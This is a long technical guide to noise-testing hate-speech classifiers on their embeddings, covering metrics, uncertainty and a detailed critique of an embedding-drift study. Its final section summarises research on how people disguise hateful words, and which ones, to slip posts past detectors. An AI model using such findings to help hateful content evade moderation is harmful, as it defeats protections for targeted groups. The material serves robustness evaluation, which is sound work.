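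The tester can also mix in another post's embedding, z₂, by computing z′ = (1 − λ)z + λz₂. If the two embeddings are unrelated and perpendicular, λ = 0.25 turns z by 18°. Of the methods here, this one has the strongest case for resembling a text edit. If context had no effect and each embedding were a plain average of its token vectors, mixing two embeddings in proportion to their token counts would give exactly the embedding of one post followed by the other. The tester should mix in only harmless posts, because adding a hateful sentence to a harmless post makes it hateful, while a hateful post stays hateful when a harmless sentence is added.

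### Vectors that match no text

A disturbed pooled embedding may not be close to the embedding of any text. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows just under 10⁴⁵ ten-token posts. But in 768 dimensions, it would take more than 10²⁰⁰ texts, however an encoder arranged them, to have one within 9° of every vector that lies 18° from a given embedding. A random 18° disturbance therefore almost always produces a vector with no ten-token post within 9° of it.

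How much it matters that a perturbed vector matches no text depends on the classifier head. A linear head responds only to movement along its weight vector w, so such a vector can still show the effect of a real edit that moves the embedding equally far along w. A head with hidden layers has learned nothing about regions with no training posts, and its errors there may never occur in use.

Results from *HotFlip* suggest that embedding vectors that match no actual text are an incomplete substitute for real edits. Its search for damaging character changes succeeded on 98% of news items against an ordinary classifier. The success rate fell to 87% after training on worst-case embedding noise and to 69% after training on real character changes.

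After disturbing token embeddings, testers can replace each disturbed vector with the nearest vector in the vocabulary. The encoder then receives vectors it already uses for real tokens, and a person can read the resulting text and label it again. But the text may be ungrammatical or have a different meaning from the original. In the BERT model that Conti and colleagues studied, the nearest neighbours of "ashamed" were "embarrassed", "proud", "shame" and "afraid", so the replacement can reverse a sentence's meaning.

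Mapping each noisy vector back to its nearest token also removes most of the noise. If token vectors are nearly perpendicular, jitter that turns one by 18° leaves it much closer to its own token than to any other, so the text does not change. With 30,000 such tokens, the noise has to turn a vector by roughly 80° before another token is often the nearest, and by then the replacement is close to random. Real vocabularies contain near-synonyms that become the nearest token at smaller angles, but common words have more of them than rare words do.

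The repair also fails deeper in the encoder. Conti and colleagues looked up the nearest tokens to the vector for "ashamed" after each layer. The tokens were still sensible in the early layers, but after the last layer they included "2005", "courses" and "productive". Pooled embeddings have no vocabulary to search for a nearest match. The tester could look for the nearest post in a large collection instead, but that post would need its own label.

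### How far masking a word moves an embedding

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) uses real token edits to detect texts altered to fool a classifier. It ranks the words in a text by importance, usually computed from the gradient, and replaces the top 20 with the mask token one at a time. After each replacement, it averages the last layer's token vectors and measures the cosine distance between this average and the original text's. A small neural network then takes the distances and importance scores in word order and classifies the text as altered or unaltered.

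The tests combined three kinds of text (film reviews, business reviews and news items), two classifiers (RoBERTa and DeBERTa) and three attack programs (two that substitute words and one that changes characters), giving 18 set-ups. With words ranked by gradient, masking one word gave an average distance of 0.014 in ordinary texts and 0.028 in altered ones.

Altered texts therefore moved about twice as far by cosine distance, but this measure grows with the square of a small angle, and the angles themselves, about 9.6° and 13.6°, differ by a factor of 1.4. Masking random words gave nearly the same distances, 0.013 and 0.026, so the whole altered text seems to be unstable, not only the words that the attack changed.

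Choosing words by gradient helped detection. Accuracy averaged 88.5% with gradient ranking, against 77.5% with random words. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, since half the test texts were altered. Accuracy with gradient ranking ranged from 75.5% to 96.8% over the 18 set-ups, and the five set-ups below 85% all involved BERT-Attack, which picks substitutes that fit the context. When a detector trained on character changes was tested on BERT-Attack, its F1 fell from 0.943 to 0.649.

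The study included only alterations that changed the classifier's decision, and the altered texts probably lie close to the decision boundary. Failed attempts might look much more like ordinary text. The study also used no hate speech, and social-media posts are usually shorter than reviews, so masking one word should move their embeddings further. The angles are more useful than the detector for a noise test, because the tester can match p and σ to a real edit, the masking of single words.

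## Running the test and measuring the damage

A noise test compares a classifier's results on clean and noisy embeddings, so everything else has to stay the same. Before the first noisy run, the tester freezes the encoder, any standardisation step, the classifier head and the threshold.

### The procedure

The threshold should be set on validation posts that are not used in the test. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of moderation under changing content, tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and chose the one with the best macro-F1 among those that caught at least 85% of toxic validation comments.

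The tester then embeds the test posts once, exactly as the live system does, and saves the vectors and their clean scores. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) also started with clean data, measuring image classifiers' error on clean photographs and then under 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. ResNet classifiers made far fewer errors on corrupted photographs than the older AlexNet, but mainly because they made fewer on clean ones. Corruption raised the error rate by a similar amount in both. The tester therefore needs the clean scores to work out how much of the error on noisy vectors is due to the noise.

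Next, the tester sets the noise strengths by picking about five displacement angles on validation posts and converting each to a p or σ. The tester then draws fresh noise K times for each post.

```
freeze encoder, scaler, head, threshold
Z = embed(test_posts)                     # once, as in live use
clean = head(scaler(Z))

for each disturbance in [mask, jitter, token_edit]:
    for each angle in angles:             # chosen on validation posts
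        s = strength_for(disturbance, angle)
        for k in 1..K:
            Zk = disturb(Z, s, seed=k)    # fresh noise for each post
            if live system rescales: Zk = Zk / length(Zk)
            save head(scaler(Zk))

for each angle in small_angles:
    save head(scaler(worst_case(Z, clean >= threshold, angle)))

save head(scaler(embed(edited_posts)))    # real edits, labelled again
compare every saved run with the clean scores of the same posts
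```

The tester should apply the threshold to each noisy copy separately. Averaging a post's scores over the draws first would hide many of the label changes caused by the noise, because jitter raises a linear head's total as often as it lowers it, so the average moves back toward the clean value.

The worst-case run needs much smaller angles than the random runs. The post about migrants flips at 1.5°, so a worst-case run at 18° would probably flip almost every post and wouldn't show which ones are fragile. Recording the smallest angle that flips each post is more useful.

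For the last run, the tester edits a few hundred test posts by hand, asks annotators to relabel them, and sends them through the whole pipeline. The angles between the original and edited embeddings show which noise strengths are realistic.

### What each measure catches

| Measure | Definition | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | Chance that a random hateful post scores higher than a random harmless one | Worse ranking |
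| Recall | Share of hateful posts that the classifier flags at the fixed threshold | Missed hate |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless posts that it flags | Wrongly flagged posts |
| Macro-F1 | Average of the F1 scores of the two classes | Worse decisions in either class |
| Share of changed decisions | Share of noisy copies whose decision differs from the clean one | Instability |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between the scores and how often posts are hateful | Scores that no longer work as probabilities |
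| Confident-error share | Share of errors made with a confidence of at least 0.8 | Errors that a review of uncertain posts would miss |

The F1 score of a class is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the posts correctly assigned to the class, FP those wrongly assigned to it and FN those wrongly left out. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, a classifier that flags nothing is 99.3% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.50. *Hate Speech Detection* (2018) found that earlier studies had mostly reported micro-averages, which pool all posts and so mainly reflect the non-hateful majority.

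Macro-F1 can still stay almost the same when recall and false alarms both rise, because the two changes offset each other. When Xin and colleagues updated a classifier with recent examples, its recall on DynaHate rose by 14 points while macro-F1 barely moved. Their figures imply that the false-alarm rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%. Every results table should therefore include both recall and the false-alarm rate.

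The share of decisions that change under noise, which Hendrycks and Dietterich call the flip probability, can be measured without labels. It includes flips that correct an error, so the tester should count flips separately for posts the classifier got right without noise and posts it got wrong.

To compute ECE, the tester sorts the posts into bins by score. With n_b of the n posts in bin b,

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |share of hateful posts in b − average score in b|

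This is the two-class version in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). Many papers instead compare accuracy with the confidence in the predicted class, which is the larger of the score and 1 − score. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through an example of this. The score version suits hate speech better, because a classifier with a threshold of 0.3 flags some posts that it scores as more likely harmless than hateful.

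A useless classifier can have an ECE of zero if it gives every post the same score, equal to the overall share of hateful posts. ECE also depends on the number of bins. Sahoo and colleagues used five, and other papers use 15. Because most posts are harmless, good calibration on them can hide poor calibration on hateful posts. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found much larger calibration errors for the positive class than for the negative class in clinical models, regardless of the number of bins.

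Confident errors can increase even when ranking improves. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, retrained a toxicity classifier with extra weight on rare groups. It became better at ranking harmless comments that mention white people below toxic comments that mention no group (AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88), but the share of those harmless comments scored above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. The tester should report the number of confident errors as well as their share of all errors, because noise that adds many low-confidence errors can lower the share while the number grows.

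### When every score moves together

In this invented example, a disturbance lowers the score of all ten posts by 0.30. The threshold stays at 0.5.

| Invented data | Clean | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of five hateful posts | 0.90, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.45 | 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 |
| Scores of five harmless posts | 0.55, 0.40, 0.38, 0.35, 0.32 | 0.25, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
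| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 0% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Changed decisions | – | 40% |
| Confident errors | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 |

AUC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. Of the 25 pairs of one hateful and one harmless post, 24 are in the right order both before and after. *proxymate* (2026) gives the general proof that applying a strictly increasing function to all the scores preserves their order.

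With a linear head, this happens whenever a disturbance adds the same vector v to every embedding and nothing rescales the result, because every total then changes by the same amount, w·v. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) warn in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that a model can keep a good AUC on new data while the best threshold moves. Besides AUC, they suggest measuring how much recall and the share of harmless posts not flagged change at each possible threshold, and averaging the squared changes.

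AUC and recall together help identify the right repair. In the example, lowering the threshold to 0.20 restores the original recall and false-alarm rate exactly. When AUC falls, changing the threshold cannot restore the lost ranking, and the classifier probably needs retraining.

### Uncertainty over posts and noise draws

A flip rate varies both because another sample of posts would give a different result and because another set of noise draws would. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the same two sources for language models, whose answers vary from run to run. More draws reduce only the second source. For n independent posts with K draws each, the formula in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, becomes

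variance of the average flip rate = (V_posts + V_noise/K) / n

V_posts is the variance of the flip probability between posts, and V_noise is the average variance between draws for the same post.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 posts lie near the boundary and flip in half the draws, while the rest never flip. The flip rate is 10%, V_posts is 0.04 and V_noise is 0.05. The 95% interval is ±1.9 percentage points with one draw per post, ±1.3 with ten and ±1.2 with a hundred. Treating the hundred draws of each post as 100,000 independent results would give ±0.2, which is far too narrow. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) recommends at least ten runs for language-model tests, and ten draws per post is a reasonable minimum here too. A hundred draws take little compute on pooled embeddings.

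The formula fails if all posts share a mask or a direction of drift, because one unlucky draw then affects every post at once. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed a method for a similar problem, in which several trained copies of a model share a test set. Applied to noise, it works like this:

1. Draw K noise seeds from the K used, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
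2. Draw n posts from the test set in the same way.
3. Compute the measure on those posts with each of those seeds, average over the seeds, and subtract the clean value on the same posts.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

Sellam and colleagues proved that the method works for simple averages such as accuracy, and conjecture that it extends to AUC and ECE.

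Related posts should stay together in step 2. A minimally edited pair from DynaHate, for example, provides less information than two unrelated posts. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

### Rare hate and balanced test sets

Most hate-speech test sets contain a far higher proportion of hateful posts than real feeds do. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) labelled random tweets from one day in eight languages and four countries, and found that 0.7% were hateful on average. The detection models it tested had a mean average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) of 9.4% on these tweets and 40% on academic datasets. In Nigeria, where 0.16% of tweets were hateful, *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) measured an average precision of 34% on random tweets and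 83–90% on conventional test sets.

Part of that gap follows arithmetically from the share of posts that are hateful. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and noise raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%. On a balanced set, precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) falls from 94% to 89%. If only 0.7% of posts are hateful, precision falls from 10% to 5%, and moderators have to review almost twice as many posts to find the same amount of hate.

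Calibration also changes with prevalence. If 80% of posts with a score of 0.8 are hateful in a balanced set, about 3% of posts with that score would be hateful at a prevalence of 0.7%, assuming each class contains the same kinds of post in both settings.

A purely random sample contains too few hateful tweets to measure recall precisely. At 0.7% prevalence, 20,000 tweets include only 140 hateful ones, so a recall of 80% would have an interval of about ±7 points. It is better to measure recall on a set with many hateful tweets, measure false alarms on a random sample, and then combine the two at the live prevalence. The random sample also includes rude posts that attack no protected group. In *HateDay*, such posts made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in a typical sample of 20,000.

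### Splitting by target and by explicitness

An average over all posts can hide a classifier's failures on one group. Surana's ordinary classifier had an overall AUC of 0.94 and an ECE of 0.013, but its error rate on comments mentioning white people was about four times that on comments mentioning no group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that language models used as hate-speech classifiers under-report misogyny relative to other hate, a gap that overall measures also hide.

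The tester should compute AUC within each group as well as overall. The overall figure also compares hateful posts about one group with harmless posts about another. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) explains that it can therefore change with the mix of groups, even if nothing changes within any group.

Small groups make ECE unreliable. Surana found an ECE of 0.144 on comments mentioning Jewish people, compared with 0.010 on the background comments, but the first figure comes from 83 comments in 15 bins. Chance gaps in sparse bins raise ECE even for a well-calibrated classifier. Several of Surana's estimates lie near the bottom of their bootstrap intervals, which suggests this bias. The bias affects a noise test less, because the test compares the same posts with and without noise, but using fewer bins with equal numbers of posts would still help.

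Implicit hate also needs its own row. If one hateful post in ten is implicit, a 60-point fall in recall on those posts lowers overall recall by only six points. Confidence is a poor warning of errors on these posts, since *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found that some language models of the time mostly gave confidences above 0.9 on implicit hate despite low accuracy.

### Common mistakes and their signs

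- The tester adds noise before standardisation while intending to add it after. Performance then collapses at a σ that looks tiny. Measuring the standard deviation of the change at the head's input settles the matter, since it should equal σ.
- The code fits a new standardisation step to the noisy posts, which can cancel a shift that the live classifier would suffer. The sign is that every noisy feature has a mean of exactly zero. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls and recommended practices* advises reusing the transformations from training on all later data.
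- The tester leaves masked embeddings unscaled. Most flips then go the same way, because the total drifts towards b. A different sign points to a related slip. In PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, the dropout layer does nothing in evaluation mode, as its documentation explains, so a tester who relies on it there will see no flips at any p.
- The tester chooses strengths on the test posts, perhaps where two classifiers differ most. The difference then shrinks on new posts. A paper that reports one strength without explaining the choice deserves suspicion.
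- The tester uses one random seed, as Sahoo and colleagues did. With separate jitter for each of 2,000 posts, this does little harm to the average. With one drift direction for all posts, the whole result rests on a single draw, and another seed may reverse the ranking of two classifiers.
- The tester reports only an average that hides a shift towards one class. An accuracy of 50% on a balanced set fits both a classifier that guesses and one that flags nothing. In the second case, recall and false alarms fall together, and nearly every changed decision goes from "hateful" to "not hateful".

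## Checking published tests of toxicity and hate-speech classifiers

Few noise tests of hate-speech classifiers have been published, and none appears to combine masking, jitter and token-like edits. The closest is the embedding-drift study by Sahoo and colleagues, who reported that tiny disturbances lowered a toxicity classifier's performance to chance level. Several of their results do not fit their own formulas.

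### Related work on single disturbances

Hate-speech researchers have used masking to find posts a classifier is unsure about, rather than to test how much masking it can tolerate. In Monte Carlo dropout, the developer leaves dropout's random masking switched on after training, runs the same post many times, and uses the spread of the scores to estimate the classifier's uncertainty. *Prediction Uncertainty Estimation for Hate Speech Classification* (2019) examines whether this works for hate speech, and Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT in *To BAN or not to BAN*. They report that the resulting reliability scores reduce the work of inspecting offensive posts and relabelling data.

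*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) tested four classifiers, made by training BERT and RoBERTa on either the Jigsaw or the ToxiGen dataset. It zeroed each model's 144 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, one at a time on 10,000 clean examples. In the two Jigsaw classifiers, zeroing the most important head raised the loss by 0.132 and 0.178, 7 to 15 times as much as in the ToxiGen ones. One head can influence many coordinates of the embedding, so masking random coordinates would probably miss this kind of dependence. A gradient-guided attack that substituted tokens cut the accuracy of all four models from 78–86% to about 0.2% or less.

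Two other studies each use one kind of disturbance. *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025) adds gradient-sign noise to token embeddings, but only while training a Bengali hate-speech classifier. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) tests robustness by editing the text of tweets, not their embeddings.

### The embedding-drift study

Sahoo and colleagues studied what happens when a company updates its language model but keeps the old classifier head. They used Civil Comments, a set of about 1.8 million reader comments from some 50 English-language news sites, and labeled comments toxic or safe using a crowdworker score of 0.5 as the cutoff. Toxicity is broader than hate speech, since a comment can be toxic without attacking any group. They drew a balanced sample of 10,000 comments, with 7,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing.

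The embeddings came from two of Alibaba's Qwen models, a base model with 0.6 billion parameters and an instruction-tuned one with 4 billion. The team took the last token's vector for each comment, rescaled it to length one, standardised the coordinates and trained a logistic regression. They then froze the head and disturbed the test embeddings in one of three ways:

- Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every coordinate
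- a push of length σ in one random direction, the same for every comment
- a random rotation through an angle of σ × 90°

They rescaled the embeddings to length one after each disturbance, and raised σ in steps from 0 to as much as 0.15.

On clean embeddings the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90. It fell by less than 5% when σ was below 0.01, but at σ = 0.028 it was 0.4975, no better than guessing, and it stayed close to 0.50 as σ rose to 0.10. Nearly all of the drop therefore occurred in a narrow band around σ = 0.01 to 0.02. At maximum strength, the results for the three disturbances were within about six points of one another.

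Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 1.2% to 22.6%. The team calls these confident errors silent failures because a developer who watches only average confidence would miss them. They conclude that developers must retrain the head after every model update.

### One σ, three very different angles

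The checks that follow are calculations from the study's formulas, not new experiments.

The abstract equates σ = 0.02 with a turn of about 1°, which is correct for the fixed push but not for Gaussian noise or the rotation. The table uses 896 coordinates, the number the study gives for its smaller model.

| σ | Gaussian noise | Fixed push | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17° | 0.6° | 0.9° |
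| 0.02 | 31° | 1.1° | 1.8° |
| 0.028 | 40° | 1.6° | 2.5° |
| 0.15 | 77° | 8.5° | 13.5° |

Sahoo and colleagues interpret the similar collapse under all three disturbances as a sign of fundamental fragility. But if all three bring the AUC to chance at the same σ, a turn of about 2° lowers it as much as one of 40°. A 2° turn in a worst-case direction could do that, but the team drew the push and the rotation at random.

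### Gaussian noise and the sudden collapse

To explain the collapse, the study's appendix compares the head's squared total with the variance that the noise adds to it. It assumes a typical total of 1 and a weight vector of length √d, so at σ = 0.02 the signal-to-noise ratio is

1 / (896 × 0.02²) ≈ 2.79

The appendix puts this ratio near a threshold of 3, below which classification supposedly falls to chance, but cites no source for the threshold. A ratio of 2.79 means the total is √2.79, or 1.67, times the standard deviation of the noise, so the noise flips the decision with probability Φ(−1.67), or about 5%, far below the 50% expected at chance. Elsewhere the appendix describes the ratio as close to 1, but even at a ratio of 1, the noise would flip only 16% of decisions at the typical margin.

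Comments near the threshold flip more often than this, so the AUC is also worth calculating. If the totals in each class follow a bell curve and the clean AUC is 0.90, Gaussian noise at σ = 0.02 would lower the AUC to about 0.84 under the study's own assumptions.

Standardisation could make the fall much larger, especially if the encoder's embeddings lie close together. The table shows the same calculation for three values of c, the average cosine between unrelated texts, assuming the standardised coordinates are uncorrelated.

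| | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.028 | σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| c = 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| c = 0.996, as in GPT-2 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Reported | over 0.85 | near 0.50 | 0.4975 | 0.46–0.52 |

None of the calculated rows matches the reported one. An encoder crowded enough to bring the AUC near 0.50 at σ = 0.02 would already have lost most of its ranking ability at σ = 0.01. Standardisation multiplies the noise by a fixed factor, so doubling σ still doubles the noise that reaches the head. If the AUC was over 0.85 at σ = 0.01, it should have been at least about 0.77 at σ = 0.02, however crowded the encoder was.

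Still, standardisation probably amplified the noise. Tsukagoshi and Sasano measured evenness on a scale from 0 to 1. Three embedding models built on large language models scored below 0.01 with classification instructions, while the much smaller E5-small scored about 0.4. The Qwen models may well be similarly uneven.

The study adds a penalty of λ = 1.0 on the head's weights to the average loss and describes this as scikit-learn's default. With 7,000 training comments, that default is about 1/14,000 on the same scale. Such a weak penalty lets the head rely on coordinates that hardly vary, where noise does the most harm. A severe fall in AUC under Gaussian noise at 31° to 40° is therefore believable, but the sudden drop between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.02 is not.

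### Why the push and the rotation should barely change AUC

The clearest problem is the fixed push, which adds the same vector to every embedding and so leaves a linear head's AUC unchanged. Rescaling to length one changes the ranking of the comments only slightly, because the lengths of the pushed embeddings differ by about half a percent even at σ = 0.15. The AUC should therefore stay close to its clean value.

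A large enough shift puts nearly every comment on the same side of the threshold and can leave the classifier's confidence high. This would explain the reported accuracy and the confident errors, but not the AUC.

The rotation amounts to adding a randomly rotated copy of each embedding to a slightly shrunken original. In a crowded encoder, most of that copy is the same for all comments and shifts their embeddings equally. The rest differs between comments and can change their order, but at σ = 0.15 it typically moves the head's total no more than Gaussian noise with σ = 0.008 would. According to the study, drift below σ = 0.01 lowers AUC by less than 5%. Yet the rotation caused the largest reported fall, 48.9%, compared with 42.7% for Gaussian noise.

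The code may have computed AUC from the final decisions instead of the scores. On a balanced test set, that AUC equals the accuracy, so a perturbation that makes the classifier flag every comment, or none, would give exactly 0.50. The study defines AUC in terms of scores, so this would be a coding error. Or the code may have mismatched comments and labels when it created the perturbed copies, which would give about 0.50 for any perturbation at any strength. Both explanations are guesses, and the code repository that the team names is the first place to check them.

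Some of the other reported figures also disagree:

- Confident errors made up 38.4% of the test comments. With an accuracy of 51.7%, that is 80% of all errors, not 72%.
- The text has ECE rising from 1.2% to 22.6%, while a figure caption has calibration error rising from 6.1% to 26.9%.
- For Gaussian noise alone to bring the AUC within sampling error of 0.50, it would have to be about 15 times as large as the typical total. Scores would then pile up near 0 and 1, and at σ = 0.028 average confidence would be above 0.95. The text gives 0.73, although a caption describes confidence in wrong answers approaching 1.0.

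The team may have mixed figures from different runs or noise strengths. That would be a much smaller fault than a wrong AUC, but it would make it hard to match each result to its σ.

### Does instruction tuning make classifiers more fragile?

The study also concludes that instruction tuning makes toxic and safe comments harder to separate. In the base model's embeddings, 12.3% of comments lay closer to the centre of the wrong class, compared with 18.7% for the instruction-tuned model. But the models also differ in size, with 0.6 billion parameters in one and 4 billion in the other, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from that of size.

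It is unclear which models the team used. The study gives 896 coordinates for Qwen3-0.6B and 1,024 for Qwen3-4B, but *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,024 and 2,560 for embedding models of those sizes. Qwen's model card confirms that the smaller one is built on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and Qwen's published configuration for Qwen3-4B also gives 2,560. An older Qwen model with half a billion parameters has 896 coordinates, so the team may have used that one or written down the wrong numbers.

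At the published embedding sizes, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 turns the smaller model's embeddings by 33° and the larger model's by 45°, so the same σ disturbs the larger model more.

The reported difference in fragility is small. At maximum drift, AUC fell by 39.2% for the base model and 41.2% for the instruction-tuned one. Both ended near chance, so the size of each fall depends mostly on the starting AUC. The results also come from only one random seed, so they are very weak evidence that instruction tuning makes a classifier more fragile.

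### What survives, and what a replication should do

In the main text, Sahoo and colleagues call their simulated updates realistic and suggest that the threshold of 1% to 2% probably underestimates the danger. But their warning that real updates may cause a different drift is in an appendix, where they also list the size of the drift in production updates as unknown.

Real updates can do serious damage. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports on three guard models, which are language models trained to screen for harmful content, after fine-tuning on entirely harmless data. The refusal rate of one, Granite Guardian, fell from 85% to 0%. The fine-tuning changed the guard model itself, so the result doesn't predict how an old head would perform on a new encoder's embeddings.

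The practical advice is therefore better supported than the numbers. A developer who changes the encoder should test the old classifier head on labelled posts before using it with the new one, and should expect to retrain it. Average confidence is a poor way to detect failure, because a logistic regression can assign wrong labels with as much confidence as correct ones.

The study's claims that a 1° drift is enough to destroy a classifier and that the type of drift hardly matters do not hold. If the drift is a fixed push, the developer can detect it without labels from the average of the new embeddings, and can largely undo it by standardising with the new averages. The claims that the failure is irreversible and that only labelled data can reveal it are therefore wrong for this type of drift.

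A replication with the same 10,000 comments would be cheap, and would settle most of what remains:

1. Save every score, and report AUC, accuracy and the share of comments flagged separately. If AUC holds up under the fixed push while accuracy collapses, the original AUC figures were wrong.
2. Measure the angle that each disturbance produces, and compare the three at equal angles.
3. Run the test with and without standardisation and with several weight penalties. Use at least ten seeds, each with a new push direction and a new rotation.
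4. Compare a base model with the instruction-tuned version of that same model.

To measure the effect of a real update, which none of these steps does, the tester can embed the same comments with two successive releases of one model and apply the old head to the new vectors. Both releases must produce vectors with the same number of dimensions. If the AUC stays near 0.90, the simulated drift was much too harsh for that update. A fall to 0.50 would show that the team was right to insist on retraining, whatever the problems with its noise tests.

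## Comparing embedding noise with real changes in hateful text

Developers can use an embedding-noise test mainly as an easy way to predict how classifiers will handle real changes in hateful text. The test is useful if the classifiers whose performance drops most under noise also do so when people respell slurs, attack new targets or move to another platform. For hate speech, the evidence on this is indirect, because researchers have studied noise and real changes separately.

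### Arguments for and against

Noise takes few resources to produce, and a tester can raise its strength in even steps while keeping everything else fixed. A new batch of real posts may differ from the old one in topic, length, authors and proportion of hateful posts all at once. Noise also requires no word lists, so the same code works for languages that have no edited hate-speech datasets. The strength still has to suit the language, because tokenizers often split words in less common languages into more pieces, so changing one word alters more tokens.

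The most serious objection is that real changes have preferred directions. Let δ be the displacement of a post's embedding when someone edits the post. If δ has mean δ̄ and covariance matrix Σ over many edits, a linear head drops its flag on a post with margin m with probability

P(flip) = Φ((−m − w·δ̄) / √(wᵀΣw))

as long as w·δ is roughly Gaussian. Jitter is the special case with δ̄ = 0 and the same variance σ² in every direction. At 18°, jitter flips the post about migrants in 1.5% of draws. Now suppose real edits also turn the embedding by 18°, but a tenth of the displacement's length always points along −w, towards "not hateful", while the rest scatters at random. The average total falls by 0.51, more than the margin of 0.4, and 73% of the edits flip the post. The displacement angle is the same in both cases.

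Noise can have preferred directions too. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) builds worst-case noise only from directions that lead from a word in the text to other words in the vocabulary. A tester can also estimate δ̄ and Σ from real edits and draw noise that matches them. This takes more work than using unfitted noise, but the tester can reuse the fitted noise on many posts.

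Another objection is that a real change may alter the correct label, a problem that edited text also has. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, concluded that testers should discard up to 70% of the examples that attack programs generate, because their meaning has changed. Testers can find and remove those examples by reading them, which they can't do with vectors that match no text. The objection is weakest for deliberate disguise, since people who disguise a hateful post want readers to understand it as before.

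Disguise also affects hateful posts far more than harmless ones, whose writers have nothing to hide. Suppose the totals for hateful and harmless posts follow bell curves centred on +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that flags totals above 0 catches 84% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. Adding independent jitter with a standard deviation of 1 to every total changes these figures to 76% and 24%. A disguise that lowers only the hateful totals by 1 cuts recall to 50% and leaves false alarms at 16%. In this example, ordinary jitter understates the share of hateful posts missed and overstates false alarms. A tester can imitate the disguise by fitting the noise separately to hateful and harmless posts.

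Researchers have tested the general question more directly on image classifiers, with mixed results. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites evidence that robustness to artificial blur predicts robustness to real blur, and other evidence that robustness to the usual artificial corruptions doesn't correlate with robustness to natural ones. It also finds that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. For text, the survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) calls for more work on the link between artificial and natural shifts. The image results suggest that an artificial disturbance best predicts robustness to a real change when it resembles that change, but independent Gaussian noise on every coordinate doesn't resemble any particular edit to a text.

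### Disguised spellings

*NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) contains 1,339 toxic comments, each in a clean version and a version with respellings written by people online. Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service, scored lowest of the tested detectors on the clean versions, at 81.4%, and highest on the respelled ones, at 67.2%. A developer who chose a detector by its clean score would have ruled out the one that did best on the respelled comments. A good noise test should predict such reversals in ranking.

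All the comments in this set are toxic, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. A detector that flagged everything would score 100% on both the original and the altered comments. Such over-flagging is less likely to explain the reversal, however, because Perspective API flagged fewer of the original comments than the other detectors did.

The damage also depends heavily on which word people disguise. In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) asked three annotators which three words they would disguise in each of 100 hateful tweets to get it past a filter. The annotators agreed well. Aggarwal and Zesch turned their choices into a ranked word list and disguised at most one listed word in each test post. The table gives the relative loss in F1 on hateful posts, averaged over 12 kinds of disguise and a range of classifiers.

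| Words disguised | Loss in F1 |
|---|---|
| Every word of more than three letters | 16% |
| One word from the annotators' list | 13% |
| One word from a list based on a model's internals | 13% |
| One word from published lists of hateful terms | 11% |
| One random noun, verb, adjective or adverb | 5% |
| One random word | 3% |

Disguising one word that people would choose to disguise did about four times as much damage as disguising a random word, and almost as much as disguising nearly the whole post. This is strong evidence that the direction of an embedding change matters in a noise test. Jitter matched only to the angle of a one-word edit can't distinguish a slur from a random word.

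The annotators' word list also hurt the classifiers as much as one from a method with access to a model's internals, although the two lists agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.42, where 1 means the same order). Human evasion therefore probably does more damage than random noise but less than worst-case noise. The classifiers were mostly older types, so the losses may differ in size for current encoders. The annotators' list was also tested only on the dataset that supplied the 100 tweets.

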